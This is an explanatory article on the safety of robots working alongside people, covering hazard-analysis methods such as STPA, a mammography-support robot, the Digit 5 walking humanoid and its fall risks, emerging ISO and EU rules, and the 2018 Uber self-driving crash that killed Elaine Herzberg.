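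In *2.6 Handling change during operation*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe two ways to recover from errors. After some errors, the worker could deal with the problem and confirm this to the robot, which then continued with its next action. After others, neither could continue, and someone had to reset the whole cell and restart the cycle.

The full reset proved more dangerous because the robot might have stopped while carrying a load in an area where a person could be. Suppose an arm halts while holding a heavy casting above the workbench. It meets every rule about movement because it is still, but someone has to remove the casting from the gripper, which was never part of the worker's job, and then clear away the half-finished parts. If the program is written for an empty gripper at the start of each cycle, restarting too early creates another hazard. After the milder kind of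 error, the worker and the robot return to a step the designers have already analysed.

RECOLL's cautious rules triggered most of the emergency stops after harmless events, such as a worker safely entering the shared area. The most dangerous situations the team observed came during or after these stops. A stricter rule is therefore not always safer, because if it stops the robot twice as often, people may have to go in and clear the cell twice as often.

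Fogliazza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their rules were restrictive enough to prevent any hazard from harming the operator. Their conclusion is convincing for blows from a moving arm, but less so for a suspended load, which can fall while the arm is still.

They also found that most of the unexpected dangerous conditions arose while the robot was doing its own tasks, not during those planned as collaborative. This is probably because the plan for a joint task already allows for a person being there. Their main recommendation was to limit access to the cell, which brings back part of what the fence used to do.

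### 1,024 ways to divide ten tasks

A hazard analysis usually examines one planned sequence, but a worker and a robot can share a job in many ways. If the job has ten tasks and either of them can do each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible allocations. If the tasks can also happen in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders and about 3.7 billion combinations of order and allocation. These counts leave out timing, such as whether the worker starts task six before the robot has finished task five.

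These numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because many tasks have a natural order and most allocations will not create a new hazard. If every hazard came from a pair of tasks, an analyst would need to check only 180 cases (45 pairs, with four ways to assign each). But if some hazards involve three tasks, the number rises to 960, almost as many as the total number of allocations. The analyst can't know in advance how many tasks a hazard will involve.

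Researchers have already built cells that reallocate tasks between people and robots during the work. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell where the worker can start any task without asking, while the robot repeatedly chooses its next task from those that remain. A camera tracks the worker's hands and the objects they handle, and a language model turns spoken requests into preferences. In an experiment with 14 participants, this freedom did not increase their perceived workload.

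The robot calculates a score for each task by multiplying several factors, and picks the task with the lowest score above zero. A task's score is multiplied by 100 if the worker has asked to do it, and by 0.01 if the worker wants the robot to do it. If the worker does a task wrongly, its score is multiplied by 0.001 so that the robot quickly corrects the mistake.

These factors can combine to send the robot to a task that a worker has asked to do. If a worker asks to put away a wrench and then puts it in the wrong place, the cost of the wrench task becomes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, compared with 1 for a task that nobody has mentioned. Other things being equal, the robot will choose the wrench task, even though the worker may be reaching back to fix the mistake.

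### Rules that hold under every allocation

Engineers can try to prove safety rules that hold under every allocation of tasks, instead of analysing each allocation separately. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into categories, and separates who does what from safety requirements that apply no matter who is in control. One such requirement might be that the arm never moves faster than its distance from the nearest person allows. If every movement command has to pass a check that enforces this rule, the proof doesn't depend on who is doing which task, so a single proof covers all 1,024 allocations.

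Merlo and colleagues use a similar idea to keep the robot away from certain tasks. Their method multiplies the costs, so a single zero rules a task out, whatever the worker prefers. A task gets a zero if the robot cannot do it, if an earlier task is unfinished, or if it could interfere with what the worker is handling. For example, while the worker is holding a screwdriver that belongs in a drawer, the robot may not put a wrench in the same drawer, because both might reach into it at once.

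*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a safety monitor written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The monitor takes the current state of the cell, assigns it a level of risk, and selects a response. The case study runs it on seven states, including a robot working alone, a person coming too close, excessive speed or force, and an emergency. The proofs cover how the monitor responds to the state it receives, not whether that state is accurate. If a faulty camera reports an empty cell while a worker is standing in it, the monitor will choose the response for an empty cell.

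A proof of this kind is stronger evidence about harm from a moving arm than an analysis of one sequence. But it covers only the hazards that somebody has written as rules, and a rule about movement does not cover RECOLL's suspended load. The model behind the rules can also be too simple. In Merlo and colleagues' task model, finishing one task can unlock others but never lock them again. If a worker opened the drawer and later closed it, the software would still treat it as open.

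Some rules also depend indirectly on how tasks are allocated. If the robot takes over a heavy part that the worker usually carries, the arm may need longer to stop. A stopping-distance rule that holds under every allocation must therefore assume the heaviest part, which slows the robot down when it carries light ones. RECOLL's designers accepted a similar trade-off. Their rules kept working in conditions that nobody had analysed, but the cell became less efficient in those conditions.

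### STPA on one handover

Before engineers can prove a rule, they have to identify the hazard it should prevent. Many older methods of hazard analysis concentrate on parts that fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also looks for accidents in which components interact unsafely even if none of them has failed, as Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*.

Lesage, in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, applies STPA to a worker handing a component to a collaborative robot. The analysis has four steps:

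1. **Define the losses and hazards, and draw the system boundary.** Here the concerns are injury, damage to equipment or components, and long interruptions to production.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what gives instructions, and what feedback comes back. It includes the worker as well as the robot and its software.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each instruction and asks whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late.
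4. **Work out why each unsafe action might happen.** The causes then lead to requirements for the design, the training or the procedure.

For gripping and holding the component, the third step gives results like these:

| What goes wrong | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The action is missing | The robot doesn't take a component that is ready | The production line stalls |
| The action is unsafe in that situation | The robot grabs the component at high speed | The robot may come too close to the worker |
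| The timing is wrong | The robot grabs before the worker has let go | The worker is in a dangerous area |
| The action ends too soon | The robot releases the component before it is secure | The component may fall |

In the fourth step, the analyst might find that the robot releases a component too early because the component is slippery, too heavy or the wrong shape, or because the robot's settings lack a check that the component is secure. The analyst might also find that a new worker misreads the robot's signals because nobody noticed that the worker needed training.

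The robot can grab too early even when every part is working. Its gripper can close on the right component with the right force, as programmed, while the worker's fingers are still there. The analysis leads to a rule that the robot must not grab until the worker has let go, and this rule can apply to every handover, however the other tasks are allocated.

Lesage also points out that STPA has no criterion for when the list of unsafe actions is complete, and that reviewing every combination produces a very large number of cases. A safety case based on STPA therefore still rests on the assumption that the analysts found all the important hazards.

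### Supporting a patient during mammography

MammoBot is a research prototype that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during mammography, the X-ray imaging used to screen for breast cancer. Patients have to hold difficult positions, and radiographers can't support them during the X-ray because of the radiation. MammoBot supports them with two robot arms, which have force sensors and a thermal imaging system to track the patient's posture. The robot can't support the patient if it is kept away from her. She is also likely to be unfamiliar with it, since she may come for screening only once every three years.

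In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) began by mapping the procedure as eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They worked with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with lived experience, and consulted the Spinal Injuries Association about the needs of people with limited mobility. The map shows whether each step is automatic, partly automatic or manual.

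They then used two methods to find hazards. In the first, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts considered what would happen if each action or decision in the procedure were missing, unwanted, early or late, or used a wrong value. The second was STPA, which the team applied to the actions of the radiographer and the patient.

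The STPA found 35 unsafe actions, 19 of which the team rated as high hazards. It also found seven common errors that could happen at any step, such as forgetting something, misreading an indicator or trusting the automation too much. The radiographer's errors tended to involve timing, attention and interpretation, while the patient's often came from movement, discomfort, misunderstanding or difficulty communicating.

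Some of the hazards in the wider analysis start with a technical fault, such as a badly calibrated sensor or a stop command that doesn't reach one of the motors. But others can occur when every component is working:

- The radiographer accepts the patient's posture before she has settled, so the robot plans its movement from a position she is about to leave.
- The patient is startled by the arms and moves, which can cause a collision.
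- The patient reports discomfort too late for the radiographer to stop the X-ray.
- The patient thinks the procedure is over, and moves before the arms have returned to a safe position.

These are ordinary things for people to do, so the team didn't want to rely on training alone to prevent them. One new requirement makes the system wait for a minimum time after the patient changes posture. Another keeps the X-ray locked until four conditions hold at once: the patient's posture is stable, their arms are still, they agree, and the radiographer confirms. After an interruption, the system must check the posture, the planned movement and the patient's readiness again.

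The system must also make task allocation clear by showing, at each step, whether the robot or the radiographer is responsible for starting the next. Otherwise the radiographer might think the robot is waiting for her when it is about to continue.

These changes are sensible but could have side effects. The team lists alert fatigue and rushed confirmation among the causes of unsafe actions, and more prompts could worsen both. Extra checks also keep the patient in an uncomfortable position for longer. The analysis relied on a model of the procedure and expert judgement, not on observations of a system in clinical use. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore present the requirements as a starting point for further testing, not as evidence that the robot is safe.

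Stopping this robot is also complicated because it may be supporting a patient, whereas a stopped robot in RECOLL might be holding a component. One requirement is that after a fault or interruption, the arms should move to a safe posture with low force and low rigidity before anyone intervenes. But the SHARD analysis rates an unintended release as a high hazard, because the patient may still be leaning on the arms and could lose her balance. The arms can therefore relax safely only if she can support herself or someone else is ready to support her.

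### When two controllers share authority

Ordinary STPA usually examines one controller's actions at a time, but a handover depends on what both sides do together. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) extend STPA to teams in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. They identify nine features of teamwork that a hazard analysis should consider, including shared authority, transfers of authority, and authority that changes during operation.

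Suppose a worker and a robot can each hold a component and move it. Each either does or doesn't do each action, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If neither holds the component, it falls. If both hold it and the robot moves it, the robot may pull the worker's hand along. Holding the component is safe for either one alone, so an analyst who considers their actions separately could miss the problem.

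The method also covers eight ways one controller can start or stop an action before the other does. For example, the robot might start to move the component before the worker stops holding it. The actions are the same as in a good handover, but they happen in the wrong order.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of actions. If the worker and the robot each had ten possible actions instead of two, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Kopeikin (2024) developed an algorithm that makes this manageable by working at a more abstract level first, and that automates part of the search. The full method, STPA-Teaming, looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Kopeikin applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This is good evidence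 that the extension is useful, but it doesn't show that the new list of causes is complete.

Most of this work comes from aviation, where the need for it is likely to grow. Kopeikin and colleagues reviewed 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found more complex teamwork in systems not yet in service than in those already in use. Their sample wasn't representative of all aerospace systems, but the finding suggests that designers are planning arrangements that existing analysis methods don't handle well.

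### Checking a table-leg handover in three ways

Once engineers have written a rule for a handover, they still need evidence that the robot follows it. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory studied BERT 2, a robot that helps a person assemble a table by handing over the legs. According to Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure should all be right before the robot hands over a leg.

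Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, checked the handover with three methods:

- **Model checking:** software explores every possible course of events in a simplified mathematical model. It can also calculate the probability that the robot meets a requirement.
- **Simulation:** the robot's real code runs with a simulated person. This captures more physical detail, but the tests cover only some of the possible situations.
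- **Experiments:** people work with the real robot. These are the most realistic tests, but cost, time and safety limit how many the researchers can run.

The team checked both safety and liveness requirements. A safety requirement rules out something harmful, such as the robot letting go of the leg too soon. Under a liveness requirement, something useful must eventually happen, such as the robot letting go when the person is ready. Both are necessary because a robot that never let go would avoid dropping the leg but would not finish the job.

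When the methods gave different results, the researchers looked for mistakes in the models or in how they had expressed the requirement, corrected them, and repeated the checks until the results agreed. This is more convincing than using one method, because each can reveal errors that another misses. But agreement doesn't help if all three methods share a wrong assumption. For example, if all three assumed a person who knew the robot and wanted the handover to succeed, their results would be a poor guide to what happens with a new worker, or with someone who turns away halfway through when a colleague calls.

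### A warehouse robot that drove off some stairs

Work can also pass from a robot to a person when the robot needs help. Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2023), in *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management*, studied a warehouse where mobile robots carry goods that people pick from the shelves. The researchers interviewed six operators and five supervisors or managers, and observed the work with robots for six hours. They examined each exchange between people and machines for three properties:

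- **Observability** means that one partner can see the other's current state. For example, a green light shows that a robot is ready for a worker to load it.
- **Predictability** means that one partner can rely on what the other will do next. A screen on the robot, for instance, tells the worker where the next robot will be waiting.
- **Directability** means that one partner can change what the other does, for example with an emergency stop.

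The robots used a stored map to avoid permanent obstacles and a laser scanner to detect people and other unexpected objects. Nobody interviewed could report a collision, and the staff trusted the robots to avoid collisions.

One robot nevertheless drove off some stairs. Staff had rearranged the racks without updating the QR codes that the robots used to work out their position. When the robot later needed its position reset, someone followed the usual procedure and pointed its reader at a code on a rack. The code gave the robot the wrong position, and it drove towards a doorway that staff had left open for ventilation during the Covid-19 pandemic. The scanner could detect objects in the robot's path but not a drop in the floor. Nobody was nearby, so the fall injured no one.

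The reader, the navigation software and the scanner all worked as designed. The accident required an outdated code, a reset and an open door, so an analysis that considered only pairs of events could have missed it. The open door was itself a safety measure, introduced to protect staff from infection.

Adriaensen and colleagues found that the reset lacked observability. The robot depended on a worker to restore its position, but people can't read QR codes, so the worker couldn't tell that the code was wrong. A label that people could read might have prevented the accident by letting the worker compare the code with the rack's real position. Such a label would be cheap, but identifying the need for it took a detailed study of how the staff actually worked. The researchers warn that analysing every function of a warehouse this way would require a team from several disciplines and a lot of time.

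## A walking robot working without a fence

Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, has built a walking robot called Digit 5 that it wants to put to work among people in factories and warehouses, with no barrier around it. Digit 5 has two legs and stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so it could fall if someone cut its power. The warehouse robot would have stayed standing on its wheels if someone had cut its power before it reached the stairs.

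### What Digit 5 does when someone approaches

Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The robot loads machines, sorts parts and carries up to 50 pounds (23 kg). Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that new sensors and AI software detect people nearby, and the robot can then stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible signals when it is about to move. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

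Agility calls this cooperative safety. The robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them, so the safety argument resembles speed and separation monitoring more than force limiting.

Earlier models all worked behind barriers, and Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains why. Up to the third generation, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if communication with it failed, the robot fell over. They later put a safety controller inside the robot, separate from the main software, and gave the robot a way to come to a controlled stop before losing power. Agility decided that even this could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept the barriers.

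The company has a commercial reason to remove the enclosures. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

The published evidence for Digit 5 is thin. Agility Robotics reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but those hours come from earlier models working behind barriers. They are useful evidence about wear and reliability, but provide almost none about how well a robot detects a person who walks up to it. Agility described cooperative safety as a hard problem it had already solved in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview published before the launch. The company gives no figures for missed detections, stopping times or falls, but it commits to measuring how its AI performs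 and to monitoring the robots in service.

The outside assessments concern earlier robots. Deploid's *Agility Robotics* lists a November 2025 headline about a safety approval recognised by OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, and Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker* mentions a successful field inspection at a working site. An inspector who approves a robot inside an enclosure has not assessed whether it is safe outside one. Evidence from customers' sites will also come later. In March 2026 Agility said it was on track to deliver a cooperatively safe humanoid that year, but *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Digit 5 will ship in 2027.

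### Why cutting the power is not enough

A safe state is the condition a machine enters when something goes wrong. For a saw or a fixed robot arm, this usually means standing still with the power off. The emergency stop is valuable because it works even when nobody knows what went wrong. A worker presses the button, and the machine can do no more harm unless it is holding something up, like the casting in RECOLL's gripper.

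Like a suspended load, a balancing robot can fall on people nearby. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report the findings of a study group at IEEE, an engineering society. The average humanoid in their data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and most have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Locking the joints can't be relied on to prevent a fall, because engineers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

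If we roughly model the average humanoid as a rigid, uniform bar that starts to topple from a lean of 5 degrees, it reaches the floor about 1.2 seconds later. When it has tipped 30 degrees, its head is moving at about 2.5 m/s and can hit someone standing 0.8 m away. The head reaches the floor at nearly 7 m/s. Svarny and colleagues calculated a limit of 0.50 m/s for their robot arm touching a worker's chest. The comparison is loose because the moving masses differ, but the fall is clearly well outside the range that force limiting allows.

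The possibility of a fall also increases the separation distance needed. In the earlier example, a robot arm could stop in time if it reacted when a walking person was 1.05 m away. A humanoid that stops walking at that distance and then topples can still hit the person, because it is 1.63 m tall. Its safety case therefore has to show either that people are too far away to be hit if it falls, or that it won't fall.

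### Other ways to stop

Engineers have several alternatives to cutting the power, and each one creates a hazard of its own.

| Response | Advantage | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | Works even if the software has failed | The robot collapses, along with anything it is carrying |
| Lock the joints | The limbs stop moving | The robot can topple in one piece |
| Stand and keep balancing | The robot stays upright | The motors stay live, and a push can make it step or swing an arm towards someone |
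| Come to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Avoids an immediate fall | The robot keeps moving for a while and needs working balance software |
| Sit or kneel | Leaves less height to fall from | The legs can trap someone on the way down, and the robot then blocks the path |
| Step away | Increases the distance | The robot may step into a second person or off an edge |

Agility's earlier Digit used the controlled stop, which engineers call a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling. This is better than letting 60 kg of machinery fall, but it means the emergency stop relies on parts of a robot that may be malfunctioning. If someone presses it because the robot is behaving strangely, and the cause is a fault in the balance software or a failed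 leg motor, the same fault may make the controlled stop fail.

A robot's movements on the way to a safe state can also be dangerous. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards require a stop to introduce no new hazards, but a humanoid in mid-stride may have to recoil or throw out an arm to stay upright. Driverless cars have a similar problem. In 2023, one dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

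Sitting down looks like the best of these responses if the robot has time. Suppose Digit 5 needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and 1.5 seconds to sit. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.9 m in that time. A robot of average height would have to detect them about 4.5 m away to finish sitting before they come within reach of a fall. It can easily do this in an open aisle, but not when someone comes around a blind corner 3 m away.

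Sensors elsewhere in the building could give an earlier warning. Koetsier reports that Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics, a safety equipment supplier, to extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors and to give staff a hand-held pendant that stops the robot. The pendant helps only if somebody is watching. The outside sensors would cover the blind corner, but they make the safety argument depend on a communication link, which was the weak point of an earlier Digit. If the robots sit down when they lose the link, a network fault could make every robot in the warehouse sit down at once, some of them perhaps in aisles people need in an evacuation.

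*Beyond the Collision*, an article from FORT in Machine Design, argues for giving a robot several levels of response so that it rarely has to use the most abrupt one. FORT sells this kind of equipment, but the argument has some independent support, since the most dangerous situations in the RECOLL cell came during or after emergency stops. But software must then judge how serious each situation is, and that judgement is much harder to verify than a switch.

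Keeping a distance also conflicts with the robot's job. The roboticist Melonie Wise points out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that wheeled warehouse robots are safe because they avoid touching things, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful. Digit 5 can be both safe and useful while it handles bins and stays away from people, but the same safety argument would not cover handing a bin to a worker.

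### Falls without a fault

ISO 10218 requires most robots' safety functions to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Prather and Keller argue that this measure is poorly suited to balance, because whether a robot recovers depends on its posture, the floor and what pushed it, so it can fall even when every component is working.

Suppose a worker bumps into a robot once per eight-hour shift, and the robot recovers 999 times out of 1,000. It will fall about once every 8,000 hours, or 125 times per million hours. Component failure rates would not include these falls, because nothing has broken.

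Agility's operating hours would be too few to settle the question even if they were all relevant. If the robots had never fallen in 65,000 hours, we could rule out, by the usual statistical rule and with 95% confidence, only rates above about 46 falls per million hours. Showing a rate below one per million would take 3 million hours without a fall, which a fleet of 150 robots working 16 hours a day would need nearly three and a half years to complete.

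That target may be too strict, since a fall in an empty aisle hurts nobody. If someone were within reach only 1% of the time, the robot could fall 100 times as often for the same number of dangerous falls. However, this assumes that a fall is equally likely whether or not someone is nearby, and people sometimes knock robots over.

Prather and Keller recommend borrowing from the car industry, where ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. They also want standard tests of balance, which didn't exist when they wrote. Without them, two manufacturers can both call their robots stable and mean different things.

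### The standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. According to the 2025 proposal, which the British trade body MTA circulated for comment, no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The text was still a working draft in April 2026 and by June had become a committee draft, which members of the responsible committee comment on. It still needs a wider vote and final approval, so customers will probably be using Digit 5 well before the standard is finished.

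Agility and suppliers such as Novanta help to write it. This is normal, because few others have experience with the machines, but it gives companies that sell robots a say in what counts as safe enough.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Part 1 deals with the robot, and ISO will develop a separate Part 2 on integrating it into a particular workplace. Part 1 therefore leaves out much of what a safety case needs to cover, because the blind corners, other traffic and tasks all depend on the workplace. ISO 10218:2025, by contrast, focuses on assessing the whole application.

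Several plausible uses fall between the standards:

| Use of a walking robot | Nearest standard | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying bins in a closed warehouse | ISO 25785-1 | The final text, and Part 2 on integration |
| The same job in a cold store | ISO 25785-1 | Hazards of freezer work, which the scope excludes |
| Factory work entirely under remote control | None of the three | ISO 25785-1 excludes such robots, and ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility |
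| Stocking shelves among customers | ISO 13482 | Tests for a robot that balances actively |
| Helping a patient out of bed | None of the three | Medical uses are outside ISO 13482, and hospitals are not industrial sites |

A robot that carries boxes from a stockroom to a shop floor would come under a different standard when it went through the door. This is a realistic possibility, since Agility Robotics names the back rooms of shops and hospitals as future markets, followed by work among customers and eventually in homes.

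ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, covers personal care robots. According to Prather and Keller, it requires manufacturers to minimise the risk of overturning or falling, but refers to wheelchair standards for stability. ISO is revising it to cover service robots more broadly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the proposed revision sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. Regulators normally handle enforcement, so its absence from an ISO standard is unsurprising. The lack of limits and test methods is more serious, because a manufacturer could follow the whole standard and still have no agreed way to show that its robot is steady enough to work near a child.

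China may fill some of these gaps with compulsory rules. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* for the news agency Xinhua, report that the country's industry ministry opened a week-long consultation in December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including mechanical and electrical safety. A further standard on ethics would cover tracing responsibility and require a person's confirmation before intimate physical contact. The ministry is consulting on whether to start these projects, so the technical requirements are still some way off.

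### Selling a walking robot in the EU

Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess and reduce its foreseeable risks, meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, compile technical documentation and declare that the machine conforms.

One of those requirements, in Annex III, bears directly on Digit: losing the power supply or the network connection must not lead to a dangerous situation. A fixed arm with brakes can usually meet this requirement by stopping, but a walking robot needs either enough reserve power and onboard control to lower itself safely to the ground or a workplace where nobody is close enough to be hurt if it falls.

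Manufacturers normally rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU recognises for a particular law. A machine that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. DIN's *Robotics* records that the German standards body began a project in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. It can't adopt the standard until the text exists. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers must base the risk assessment on current technical standards and should also consider the state of science and technology.

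The Regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" rather than "artificial intelligence". An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any safety function with such behaviour. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) interpret the phrase as covering only systems that continue to learn in use. It would not cover a network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes.

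That distinction is legally convenient but fits the technical problem poorly. A frozen network can miss a crouching worker just as easily as one that is still learning. The Regulation partly makes up for this with a second list, which includes devices that detect people. A notified body may still have to assess these devices if no harmonised standard covers them. Digit 5's person detection would probably need an outside assessment by this route, even if its software never changes after sale.

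A software update may count as a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or further measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations for the affected machine or part.

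The reference to stability could matter a great deal for a walking robot. If a warehouse fits a heavier gripper that Agility did not plan for, and the robot then needs new protection against falling, the warehouse may legally become the manufacturer. An update that Agility planned from the start would not count as a substantial modification, even if it greatly changed how the robot walks. The original risk assessment would have to cover the update, which is difficult if nobody has written the update yet.

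An EU amendment published on 24 July 2026 puts the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery solely in the Machinery Regulation, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Commission still has to write the new requirements, and Taylor Wessing expects them by 2 August 2028 (*The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For up to 18 months, manufacturers may be selling AI-driven machines under the new Regulation without the AI requirements meant to accompany it.

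### How far a safety case can help

The Machinery Regulation doesn't require a safety case, but a manufacturer without a harmonised standard needs a way to connect its tests to the law's broad requirements. Wolny and colleagues consider a safety case well suited to this. For Digit 5, the top claim might be that nobody is harmed if the robot loses power or communication. Claims below it would cover the reserve power, the time needed to sit, the detection of people and the distance they keep, each with its evidence. A notified body could then see that a good result for sitting on a flat floor is no evidence that the robot can sit safely on a ramp with a full bin.

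There are few examples to compare this safety case with, because safety cases are rare in machinery. Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed one for AI in a machine. Researchers also disagree about how to structure the argument. One popular method divides a claim of "sufficient" safety into claims about sufficient training data and a sufficiently accurate model. But how accurate the model must be depends on the rest of the system, so an assessor can't judge the parts separately. Following the published guidance does not guarantee that the argument is strong, or that a notified body will accept it.

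Wolny and colleagues observe that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why a machine that meets all its requirements is safe. A manufacturer could therefore show that a machine meets every clause and still leave a hazard unaddressed because the legislators didn't consider it.

They suggest collecting field data for assumptions that nobody can yet support. With Digit 5, one such assumption is how often people bump into it. Agility could film workers around the existing enclosures to learn how fast they walk and how often they cut corners, but it can't count collisions with a robot that nobody can reach. A trial without barriers would supply that number, but the people in it would be relying on a safety case that still lacked it. Padding the robot, limiting its load and letting only trained volunteers near it would reduce the risk, but the trial would then record only collisions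 with people who knew to be careful.

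## The 2018 Uber test-car death and the question of responsibility

In 2018, Uber was already testing self-driving cars without barriers on public roads in Arizona, among pedestrians who had not volunteered for the trial. At 9:58 pm on 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber was paying Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

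Vasquez later pleaded guilty, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Whether that was fair depends largely on what each could have done to prevent the crash. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame.

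### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, when the radar detected Herzberg, who was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The system tracked her until the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

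| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
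| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system changed its classification of the woman crossing the road, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to a pedestrian. The system could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

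When the system finally recognised an emergency, it held off braking for a second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Once the second had passed, the system would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this would prevent the collision. By then it was too late for that, so the system planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

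By a rough calculation, full braking when the emergency began could in principle have stopped the car just short of Herzberg. The recorded speeds put it about 22 m from her at that moment, and police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m. But Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, by the same calculation, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph even without the one-second delay. The system lost far more time in the 4.4 seconds before the emergency began, when it was tracking her without predicting that she would cross.

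### Two safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere, and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber was also able to resolve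 the technical obstacles to keeping Volvo's system on. It changed the frequency of its own radar and agreed with Volvo how the brakes should set priorities, and it left Volvo's system on when it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

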